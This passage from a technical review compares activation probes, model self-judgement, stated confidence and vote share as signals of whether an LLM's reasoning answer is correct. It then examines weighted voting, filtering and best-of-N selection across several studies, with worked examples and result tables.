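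The effect varies by test set. It is large on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-8B's AUROC was 0.723 with reasoning and 0.852 without. On GPQA-Diamond, the two modes were almost equal, at 0.742 with reasoning and 0.735 without. The paper's table shows only that the mode without reasoning came closer to its lower guessing ceiling on GPQA-Diamond, though the paper describes this mode as winning there. The reasoning mode still makes far fewer errors, so these results are not a reason to switch reasoning off.

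### A probe against the model's own verdict

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder compared a probe with the model's yes/no judgement of its own answer. The model that solved the problem is shown its solution in a separate pass and judges whether it is right. The probe reads the activations from that pass just before the model gives its verdict.

The three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, are ordinary chat models that write short solutions. The probe used the 32 attention heads that best separated right from wrong answers in the training data. Five small neural networks, each with one hidden layer of 128 units, turned the heads' activations into scores, which the researchers averaged. The networks trained on roughly 7,000 labelled answers per model and dataset, whereas the judge needed none.

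They evaluated each score by how many errors a reviewer would catch with limited time. If $R_m$ is the share of all wrong answers found by reviewing the lowest-scoring fraction $m$ of answers, and $\pi_0$ is the share of answers that are wrong, then

$$\int_0^1 R_m\,dm = \frac{\pi_0}{2} + (1-\pi_0)\,\text{AUROC}$$

AUROC therefore averages over every possible amount of review, giving the same weight to reviewing 80% of the answers as to reviewing 5%. Two scores with similar AUROCs can differ a lot in how many errors they catch at the amount of review a user can manage. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the judge's AUROC was slightly higher than the probe's, 0.873 against 0.858. But reviewing only the 5% of answers that each method scored lowest caught 40% of the errors with the probe and 31% with the judge.

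The table gives the results on MATH. The last two columns, calculated from the reported figures, show how many of the answers in the lowest-scoring 5% were wrong.

| Model | All answers that were wrong | Probe AUROC | Judge AUROC | Wrong in probe's lowest 5% | Wrong in judge's lowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18% | 0.914 | 0.822 | 93% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27% | 0.888 | 0.848 | 92% | 85% |
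| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 0.865 | 0.696 | nearly 100% | 79% |

The probe's advantage on MATH is only 1.3 to 5.5 percentage points on the paper's measure, the share of all errors caught. It looks small mainly because errors are so common. If half of the answers are wrong, a reviewer who checks 5% of all answers can catch at most 10% of the errors.

The judges' AUROCs on MATH fell to 0.602, 0.614 and 0.522 when the printed verdict replaced the probability of "yes". Comparing the probe with those figures would have greatly exaggerated its advantage.

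The judge was still at a disadvantage because it had no training. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a classifier trained on the judge's score and other features of the output would be a fairer comparison. A classifier trained on seven simple text features, such as the number of words and digits and the size of the final answer, reached an AUROC of 0.780 to 0.802 on MATH. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did much better than the judge. The probe outperformed this classifier on all three models, by 0.085 to 0.113, and the probe's AUROC fell by only 0.012 to 0.015 when the researchers removed the part of the activations that the text features could predict linearly.

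A yes/no score also isn't always a good probability. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a similar true/false judgement in an 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The Brier score was 0.36 or 0.37, depending on the prompt. This was better than the 0.43 from using the average likelihood of the answer's tokens, but worse than the 0.25 from scoring every answer 0.5.

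Xi and colleagues' probe also did modestly better than confidence stated in words when they compared traces answering the same question. Their questions were factual, so the gap may be quite different in mathematics.

### The probe across difficulty levels

MATH's difficulty levels allow a partial check of whether the probe is just detecting hard problems. Gulati and Wunder split each model's test answers by level, which gave 15 groups with error rates from 3.7% to 74.8%. The probe's AUROC was between 0.810 and 0.936 in every group. It was higher than the judge's in all 15, by 0.021 to 0.188, and by 0.045 to 0.154 at the hardest level.

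These results show that the probe's advantage doesn't depend on mixing easy and hard levels, although the paper gives no confidence intervals for individual levels. The probe may still rely partly on differences in difficulty within a level, which is acceptable for detection.

### When the probe comes from another mathematics dataset

The comparison changes when the probe is trained on one dataset and tested on another. The table shows AUROCs on MATH for classifiers trained on MATH or on GSM8K.

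| Model | Probe trained on MATH | Probe trained on GSM8K | Judge, untrained | Text features trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.822 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.848 | 0.772 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.696 | 0.771 |

The judge outperformed the probe for all three models when the probe was trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH. When the probe was trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, the judge still did better for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but the probe did better for Llama, scoring 0.757 to the judge's 0.697.

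The text features performed only slightly worse when transferred to MATH. Removing their influence from the activations made transfer much worse, although it had barely reduced performance when training and test data came from the same dataset. The corrected probes trained on GSM8K had AUROCs of only 0.567, 0.624 and 0.448 on MATH. The relationship between text features and activations differs between the two datasets, so a correction fitted on one can introduce errors on the other.

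These drops may not be due to the change of problems alone, because the researchers ran GSM8K with 16-bit weights and a 2,048-token limit but MATH with 8-bit weights and a 4,096-token limit. Zhang and colleagues found a loss of only 0.04 for the same change of problems on a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The two studies differ in their models, their probes and the point at which they read the activations, so comparing them can't show whether long reasoning helps a probe transfer to new problems.

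### Using a score to decide where to spend more computation

A user who detects a doubtful answer can also ask the model to try again. Gulati and Wunder tested this on GSM8K by taking the lowest-scoring 10% of problems and deciding each answer by a vote over five new solutions. For Llama 3.1 8B, choosing those problems with the probe raised accuracy by 2.2 points more than choosing the same number at random, and by 1.2 points more than choosing them with the judge. For Gemma 3 12B, the probe's gain over random choice was 0.9 points, and the judge did equally well.

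A better error detector doesn't always produce a larger gain, because some wrong answers stay wrong after another attempt. Voting over five solutions for every problem corrected 120 of Llama's wrong answers but made 28 right answers wrong. The ideal score for deciding when to try again would predict whether a new attempt will change the outcome, which neither the probe nor the judge was designed to do.

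### Vote share, stated confidence and yes/no judgement on hard questions

In a small experiment, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compares three signals that need no training. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, and it answered 50 GPQA-Diamond questions and 50 AIME problems. One signal was stated confidence, averaged over ten ratings. Another was a yes/no self-judgement, measured as the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its most common answer was correct.

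The table gives the GPQA-Diamond results. Rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of answers by score tracks whether the majority answer was right, with 0 meaning no relationship. The average error is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, with answers accepted in order of score, and lower is better.

| Score | Questions with a usable score | Rank correlation (95% interval) | Average error | Calibration error |
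|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 50 | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.57) | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 0.21 (−0.10 to 0.49) | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Yes/no self-judgement | 50 | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.45) | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Average of the three rankings | 50 | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.55) | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the signals. Stated confidence has the lowest average error, but only on the 39 questions where the model gave a readable rating, and Ding notes that these were a favourable subset. The combined score's low calibration error may also be partly automatic, because averaged rankings centre on the middle of the scale and the model's majority answer was right about half the time in Ding's larger samples.

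On AIME, all three signals were weak. The model gave readable ratings on only 3 of the 50 problems, so the test provides almost no evidence about stated confidence there. The yes/no self-judgement had a rank correlation of 0.12 with correctness.

Ding's larger dataset shows why a fixed threshold on the vote share is risky. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course each sampled 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of GPT-4.1's sets of 50, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of its sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 showed high agreement on a wrong answer for every participant who tried them, even though the participants wrote their own prompts.

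Some of the agreement may come from the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the confidence intervals overlap. Shuffling the options between traces would keep a preference for one letter from inflating the vote share.

Ding repeated the measurement on three Claude models, using 48 GPQA-Diamond questions and ten samples per question. According to the paper, these models reason internally even when the prompt asks for a direct answer. When at least 80% of a model's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong on 43% of questions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus reached that level of agreement most often, on 88% of the questions, but Sonnet was more accurate overall.

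Using a second model from another company only partly guards against such errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of the questions they shared, and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Ding calculated that chance would produce a match only 31% of the time, given how often each model picked each option.

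## Choosing an answer from many traces: probe scores against the plain vote

A large majority of traces can agree on a wrong answer, as they often did in Ding's samples. If at least one trace reached the right answer, ranking the traces for that problem by score could still recover it. Evidence is split on whether probe scores do this. Two studies from early 2026 report gains of about 1 to 8 points over the plain vote, but the broadest test of weighted voting, published that September, found no reliable gain.

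### Best-of-N, weighted voting and filtering

Best-of-N returns the answer of the highest-scoring trace, regardless of how many other traces agree with it. Weighted voting adds up the scores of the traces that give each answer, instead of counting each trace as one vote, and returns the answer with the highest total. Filtering drops the lowest-scoring traces, often half of them, and then takes a plain or weighted vote among the rest.

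If trace $i$ gives the answer $a_i$ and has the score $s_i$, the weighted vote returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a) = \arg\max_a\; n_a\,\bar{s}_a$$

where $n_a$ is the number of traces that gave the answer $a$ and $\bar{s}_a$ is their average score. A less common answer $b$ therefore beats the most common answer $a$ only if

$$\frac{\bar{s}_b}{\bar{s}_a} > \frac{n_a}{n_b}$$

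In the invented example from the first section, five traces ended in 204 and three in the right answer, 73. If each answer's probe scores are added up, 73 wins only if its traces have an average score more than 5/3, or about 1.67, times that of the traces for 204. With averages of 0.80 and 0.45, the ratio is 1.78 and 73 wins by 2.40 to 2.25. If the traces for 204 averaged 0.60, the ratio would be 1.33 and 204 would win by 3.00 to 2.40, even though the probe still gives the traces for 73 a higher average score.

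The other two methods depend on the individual scores. Suppose the three right traces score 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. The table shows the answer each method returns under two sets of scores for the wrong traces.

| Method | Wrong traces score 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.95 (average 0.45) | Wrong traces score 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.65, 0.90 (average 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 204 | 204 |
| Best-of-8 | 204 | 204 |
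| Weighted vote | 73 | 204 |
| Drop the lowest four, then a plain vote | 73 | 73 |

Best-of-8 fails in both cases because one wrong trace has a very high score. Filtering succeeds in both because the four lowest-scoring traces are all wrong.

Filtering depends only on the order of the scores, but weighted voting also depends on their scale. Adding 0.2 to every score in the first case leaves the ranking unchanged but makes 204 win again, by 3.25 to 3.00. A probe can therefore have a good AUROC and still hardly ever change the result of a vote, because its scores are too close together. With eight traces, the narrowest possible lead is four votes to three, and overturning it requires the trailing answer's average score to be more than 1.33 times the leading answer's. If all the scores lie between 0.7 and 0.9, that ratio can't exceed 1.29, so the weights can only break ties.

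### STEP: an ordinary probe with 64 traces

The clearest positive result for an ordinary probe comes from STEP, a method Liang and colleagues published in January 2026. STEP takes the last layer's vector at the end of each paragraph of the chain of thought. A network with one hidden layer of 512 units scores each vector, and the trace's score is the average of these scores.

They trained a separate scorer for each model on HMMT problems from 2012 to 2023. The model wrote 64 traces per problem, a program checked the final answers, and the researchers randomly selected 5,000 right traces and 5,000 wrong ones. They labeled every paragraph in a trace as right or wrong according to the trace's final answer.

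To isolate the effect of the weights, they applied three kinds of vote to the same 64 traces per problem and repeated this over four independent runs. One vote used weights from a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Vote | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Plain | 86.7 | 65.0 | 68.1 |
| | Reward-model weights | 87.5 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
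| | STEP weights | 90.0 | 71.7 | 69.2 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Plain | 83.3 | 70.0 | 67.1 |
| | Reward-model weights | 83.3 | 71.7 | 66.4 |
| | STEP weights | 85.0 | 75.8 | 68.5 |

The STEP weights gave the best result in all six comparisons. The largest gain over the plain vote was 6.7 points, or two more problems out of 30, for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on HMMT. The gains on AIME were one problem and half a problem, averaged over the four runs.

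The comparison doesn't include a vote weighted by trace length. Wrong traces tend to be longer. On one AIME problem, Liang and colleagues found that wrong traces averaged 42,500 tokens and right ones 35,300. Giving shorter traces more weight might therefore achieve part of the gain without using activations.

The full STEP method also saves computation by stopping some traces early. When the stored data for 64 unfinished traces fills the processor's memory, ordinary software makes some of them wait, while STEP deletes the trace with the lowest average score so far. On AIME 2025, this cut the time per problem for Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 1,430 to 675 seconds and the number of tokens by 22%. Accuracy was 88.3%, higher than the plain vote's 86.7% but lower than the 90.0% from weighting all 64 finished traces.

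### One-Token Verification: reading the whole trace

An ordinary probe reads one vector at a time, and that vector serves mainly to predict the next token. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scorer that reads what the model has stored about every earlier token.

As a language model writes, each layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token and keeps them in memory. To process a new token, the layer computes a query vector $q$ and compares it with the stored keys. It then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match:

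$$h = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{D})}{\sum_l \exp(q\cdot k_l/\sqrt{D})}$$

Here $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $D$ is the length of the vectors. The stored keys and values are called the KV cache.

One-Token Verification adds a special token at the point where the user wants a score. For this token only, the model replaces each matrix $W$ that produces queries, keys or values with $W + RS$, where $R$ and $S$ are much smaller trained matrices. Training $R$ and $S$ lets the token's attention pick out signs of error anywhere in the trace and at every layer. A small network turns the token's final vector into a score between 0 and 1. The model's ordinary weights stay the same, so its reasoning doesn't change. Each score takes a single pass for one token.

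The training labels start at 0.5 and move in a straight line towards the outcome. For token $t$ of a trace with $T$ tokens, the label is

$$c_t = 0.5 + (y-0.5)\,\frac{t}{T}$$

where $y$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Halfway through a right trace, for example, the label is 0.75. Scores from the middle of a trace aren't probabilities of success, so the researchers averaged the scores over the last 100 tokens. For the AIME tests, they trained on eight traces for each problem in DAPO17K, a large mathematics collection that supplies only final answers.

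They then generated 256 traces for each test problem and repeatedly drew 128 of them. Each weighted vote first dropped the lowest-scoring half of the drawn traces. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 64 draws. The yes/no column weights traces by the model's yes/no self-judgement, with the same filtering.

| Model and test set | One trace | Plain vote | Yes/no weights | One-Token weights | One-Token best-of-128 | Oracle |
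|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 60.3 | 75.4 | 79.1 | 83.3 | 73.4 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 66.5 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 53.9 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 26.3 | 44.2 | 44.4 | 46.6 | – | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 19.3 | 28.4 | 32.7 | 33.9 | – | 57.0 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 51.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 63.2 | 83.8 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2025 | 36.4 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 49.6 | 47.1 | 68.8 |

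One-Token Verification beat the plain vote in all six rows, by 2.3 to 7.9 points (about 5 on average). The yes/no weights gained about 1.5 points on average. Five separate reward models also did worse than One-Token Verification in every row.

Not all of these models were reasoning at length. Zhuang and colleagues probably ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, since it got 26% right on a single attempt at AIME 2024. On a larger set of AIME problems, Althoubi measured 19% for the model with reasoning off and 72% with it on.

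Zhuang and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe as a baseline, using only the final scoring network on the last layer's vector, without the extra matrices or access to the KV cache. Votes weighted by its scores were consistently less accurate than One-Token Verification's as the number of traces varied, so the method's results can't be credited to an ordinary probe. The comparison doesn't show how much the extra capacity and the wider access each contributed, because both changed at once.

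### Why the highest score is a poor guide

With the same scorer, best-of-128 did worse than the weighted vote in all four rows where both appear, and worse than the plain vote in three of them. Averaged over all the scorers Zhuang and colleagues tested, best-of-N was more than ten points less accurate than weighted voting, although both use the same traces.

Best-of-N picks the trace with the highest score, so a single wrong trace with a very high score can decide the answer. This becomes more likely as the number of traces grows. Suppose each wrong trace independently has a 2% chance of scoring above every right trace. The chance that at least one does so is about 8% with four wrong traces and about 73% with 64. A weighted vote adds up many scores, so one mistaken score has little effect.

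Stopping traces early reduces accuracy more. In one version, Zhuang and colleagues started 128 traces and deleted the lower-scoring half after every 300 tokens until one remained. This used nearly 90% fewer tokens, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored only 67.0% on AIME 2024 and 49.0% on AIME 2025. Those scores are 6.7 and 2.4 points above a single trace but far below the plain vote over all 128. This may be partly because probes could predict little about a particular attempt from its first few hundred tokens.

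Best-of-N can still work with a different scorer. *TrajSelector* (2025) uses a 0.6-billion-parameter scorer that reads the activations at the end of each step, and reports that picking the highest-scoring of 32 traces beat majority voting by 4.6 points. *Tracing the Traces* scores traces by how the activations change between the start and end of the reasoning. It reports using up to 70% fewer tokens than majority voting, with the same or better accuracy on average.

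### Hidden-State Reward Models

Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, designed a probe called a hidden-state reward model specifically for ranking traces of the same problem. It passes the last-layer vectors at the ends of up to 100 reasoning steps through a two-layer transformer with 2 to 3 million parameters. It then averages the results and converts them to a score.

For each training problem, the scorer compares every right trace with every wrong one. If $P$ is the set of right traces, $N$ the set of wrong ones and $s$ a trace's score, the loss is

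$$L = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}\log\big(1+\exp(-(s_i-s_j))\big)$$

The ranking loss falls as right traces score further above wrong ones for the same problem, so a score that reflects only the problem's difficulty can't reduce it. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, this loss gave a within-question AUROC of 0.718 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 85.9%. Binary cross-entropy, which most correctness probes use, gave 0.687 and 83.9%. On MATH-500, the difference in accuracy was only 0.3 points.

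Li and Zhu don't report a majority vote, so we can't tell from their paper whether HSRM beats one. Most of their tests used Qwen3 models with long reasoning turned off. Across four mathematics sets and four model sizes, HSRM matched or beat a text-based scorer with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 cases. A 7-billion-parameter reward model did better on the harder sets.

Simple scores came close to HSRM. For each of the 16 cases, the researchers chose whichever measure of token probability, entropy or length worked best on the test problems, which gave the simple scores an unfair advantage. HSRM did better in 12 cases, tied in two and did worse in two, and it averaged about 0.6 points higher.

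For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with reasoning off, HSRM's best-of-8 accuracy was 87.0%, and Althoubi measured 89.4% for a plain vote over eight traces. This comparison is loose because the sampling settings and test problems differed. It doesn't show that the vote is better, but it shows why the missing plain-vote baseline matters.

Li and Zhu also ran a small test with reasoning on, comparing reading the whole trace with reading only the text written after the chain of thought. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, reading only the final text raised the within-question AUROC from 0.672 to 0.884. Activations in the middle of the reasoning may reflect a mistake that the model later corrects. Best-of-8 accuracy rose only from 86.3% to 87.0%. The reported percentages fit a test of 100 problems, so the gain is less than one problem.

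### Althoubi's 280 tests

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* contains the main negative result. Althoubi compared a plain vote over eight traces with seven weighted votes on eight models and five test sets, for a total of 280 tests. Six of the weighted votes used a single signal as the weight: the probe score, token entropy, log-probability, trace length, agreement or hedging words. The seventh used Althoubi's combined score of all six.

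None of the 280 tests showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five p-values were below 0.05, compared with the 14 expected by chance, and the smallest was 0.016. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of the 65,576 decisions. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

Of these 280 tests, 40 used the signal that Althoubi labels "probe" as the weight, and another 40 used it as one of six inputs to the combined score. The other 200 didn't use it. That label covers both a last-token probe and the model's own verification of its answer, and Althoubi doesn't say outright which one supplied the weight. Althoubi also doesn't give results for each method, so the probe's own performance is unknown.

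In at least 40 tests, the weighted vote had almost no chance of differing from a plain vote. These tests used agreement, one of the six weights, and giving more weight to answers that appear more often can't change which answer wins. Leaving out these tests lowers the rate at which the two votes choose the same answer only to 98.2%, so the other weights also rarely changed the result.

The lack of significant results is weaker evidence than it seems, because after correction for 280 tests the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.00018. To reach that in an exact test on the problems where only one of the two votes is right, the weighted vote would have to correct at least 13 of the plain vote's wrong answers and introduce no new errors. On MATH-500, the plain vote left Althoubi's four reasoning models with only 15 to 18 wrong answers each. The largest gain in Liang and colleagues' table,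 6.7 points, would equal six of Althoubi's 90 AIME problems, which is also too few to reach significance.

Averaged over the methods and models, the weighted votes gained 0.6 points over the plain vote on AIME and 0.15 points on MATH-500. If the plain vote was right every time the two differed and the weighted vote was wrong, the overall gain was about 0.2 points. The probe could have had a large effect despite this average only if few models showed it or the other weights often did harm.

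### How the number of traces changes the result

Althoubi used eight traces per problem, while Liang and colleagues used 64 and Zhuang and colleagues used 128. The number matters because when the correct answer isn't the most common one, adding traces makes a plain vote less likely to choose it, but a weighted vote can still recover it.

In the earlier example of concentrated errors, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose the probe scores every right trace 0.8 and every wrong trace 0.6. The table shows how often each vote returns the right answer; the figures for 64 traces are approximate.

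| Traces | Plain vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 8 | 38% | 52% |
| 64 | 20% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% |

With enough traces, the vote shares settle near 0.4 for the right answer and 0.5 for the wrong one, so the right answer's traces must score more than 1.25 times as high. The ratio here is 1.33, so the weighted vote eventually picks the right answer every time. If the wrong traces scored 0.7, the ratio would be only 1.14, and the weighted vote would eventually pick the wrong answer every time. More traces therefore help a probe only on problems where it scores right traces high enough above wrong ones to make up for the difference in votes.

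Such problems are rare in an easy test set. In Althoubi's study, Qwen3-8B's vote was right on 96.4% of MATH-500, which leaves few answers to correct. A scorer had much more room to improve accuracy on HMMT 2025, where a plain vote over 64 traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking got 65.0%.

### Differences in training and filtering

The scorers also differed in how many wrong traces they were trained on. Althoubi fitted the signals on MATH-500, where the four reasoning models produced only about 150 to 170 wrong traces each. Liang and colleagues' scorer was trained on 5,000 wrong traces, from problems much closer in style to the test problems. If Althoubi's weight came from the trained probe, the shortage of wrong traces could largely explain why it had so little effect.

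Althoubi notes that the 280 tests cover weighting but not filtering. Zhuang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME 2024 show that filtering can matter a lot for some scores and very little for others. The plain vote was 75.4% accurate in that setting.

| How the trace's score was computed | Weighted vote, all traces | Weighted vote, lowest half dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the last 100 tokens | 82.1% | 83.3% |
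| Average over all tokens | 75.9% | 82.2% |

Weighting votes by probe score alone produced most of the gain when the scores came from the last 100 tokens. When scores were averaged over the whole trace, weighting alone did almost nothing, but dropping the lowest-scoring half of the traces added more than six points. This would be expected if the averaged scores rank traces well but lie close together. The training labels start at 0.5 for every trace, which pulls the averages towards one another.

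Filtering can't explain Liang and colleagues' gains, because they kept and weighted every trace when comparing methods on the same traces. It could explain some of Althoubi's result if the signals there were better at ranking the traces than at giving them widely spaced values. Althoubi released the signal values for every trace, so this can be checked.

Users have to choose the scoring window and the share of traces to drop before they know the answers. The settings that Zhuang and colleagues tried gave accuracies from 75.8% to 84.0% on these test problems. Their default wasn't the best, but a user who picked the settings using other problems might do somewhat worse.

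### Thirty problems and the wrong kind of interval

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so Qwen3-4B-Instruct's rise from 75.4% to 83.3% is a net gain of 2.4 problems, averaged over the draws.

Zhuang and colleagues give a spread of ±1.6 points for each of those two figures, which makes the gain look more certain than it is. Like the error ranges in Del and colleagues' AIME results, the spread leaves out the variation between sets of problems. It also understates the variation from drawing traces, because any two draws of 128 from the same pool of 256 share about half their traces.

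If the gain came from two or three problems changing from wrong to right, the standard error over problems would be about 5 points, and a 95% interval would include zero. Running the same problems four times, as in the STEP comparison, doesn't remove this uncertainty. Althoubi did resample problems to compute confidence intervals.

There is stronger evidence that weighting the votes helps than there is for how much it helps. The weighted vote did better than the plain vote in all six comparisons by Liang and colleagues and all six by Zhuang and colleagues. Many of the same test problems appear in more than one comparison, but the comparisons cover five models and two quite different scorers, so it would be surprising if luck explained all twelve results. Both teams were testing their own methods, so a test by someone else on several hundred new competition problems would be more convincing.

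### Mathematics and science

The gains are much smaller in science than in mathematics. In the same-trace comparison, the STEP weights added an average of 4.4 points on the two mathematics sets and 1.3 points on GPQA-Diamond, which is two or three questions out of 198.

Liang and colleagues also tested the full method, with early stopping, on code and logic. In EquiBench, the model has to decide whether two programs do the same thing, and DivLogicEval consists of multiple-choice logic questions. The table gives the gain over a plain vote in percentage points.

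| Test set | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | +1.6 | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| HMMT 2024 and 2025 | +6.3 | +3.4 | +1.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +0.4 | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| EquiBench | +3.6 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| DivLogicEval | +1.4 | +1.5 | +0.3 |

The scorers were trained only on mathematics, which could explain only part of the weak results on science, since they did better on code than on AIME. AIME also left less room for improvement, because the plain vote was already above 83% for every model.

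The multiple-choice format of GPQA-Diamond may make weighting less effective. Wrong answers agree more often there than on AIME, so a wrong answer that leads the vote may lead by more, and the right traces then need a larger score advantage to overtake it. Some right answers are also lucky guesses, which no scorer can detect. Zhuang and colleagues and Li and Zhu tested only mathematics, so the evidence for science comes almost entirely from STEP. Xi and colleagues found that neither the probe nor the vote was consistently ahead on factual questions.

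### Two or four traces

A probe has an easier task when there are only two traces. If they disagree, the vote is tied, so any difference in score decides the result and the 5/3 kind of condition doesn't apply. Let $D$ be the share of problems on which exactly one of the two traces is right, and $q$ the probability that the probe scores that trace higher. Compared with breaking the tie at random, accuracy rises by

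$$D\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If exactly one trace is right on 20% of problems and the probe picks it 60% of the time, the gain is 2 points.

Yudin measured a gain of about this size with a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model. The probe used the average, standard deviation and final-token value of activations from eight layers. Like HSRM, it was trained on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. On MATH, it beat majority voting by 2.1 points with two samples, and the difference was positive in all three training runs. With four samples, the gain was 0.6 points (standard deviation 1.0) and wasn't statistically significant.

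The gain probably shrinks because four samples produce fewer ties. When three of them agree, the fourth needs a score three times their average to win a weighted vote. A selector that takes the highest score can overrule the three more easily, but will often be wrong when it does. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Yudin's probe with four samples scored 56.4% and majority voting scored 51.3%.

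Yudin also found that a classifier with a higher AUROC than a probe trained on pairs could still be worse at choosing answers. This can happen when a pooled AUROC mostly reflects question difficulty.

With so few traces, a probe can also appear useful because it avoids answers that a program can't read. This helps explain why simple features matched Kirin's probe on a logic task. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers among four attempts, the probe picked a right answer 34 times and the simple features 35 times, compared with 23 expected from random choice. On 34 of the 39 questions, at least one attempt had no readable answer, and on 26 of those, avoiding such attempts guaranteed a right choice. A plain vote that ignores unreadable answers gets the same benefit without a probe.
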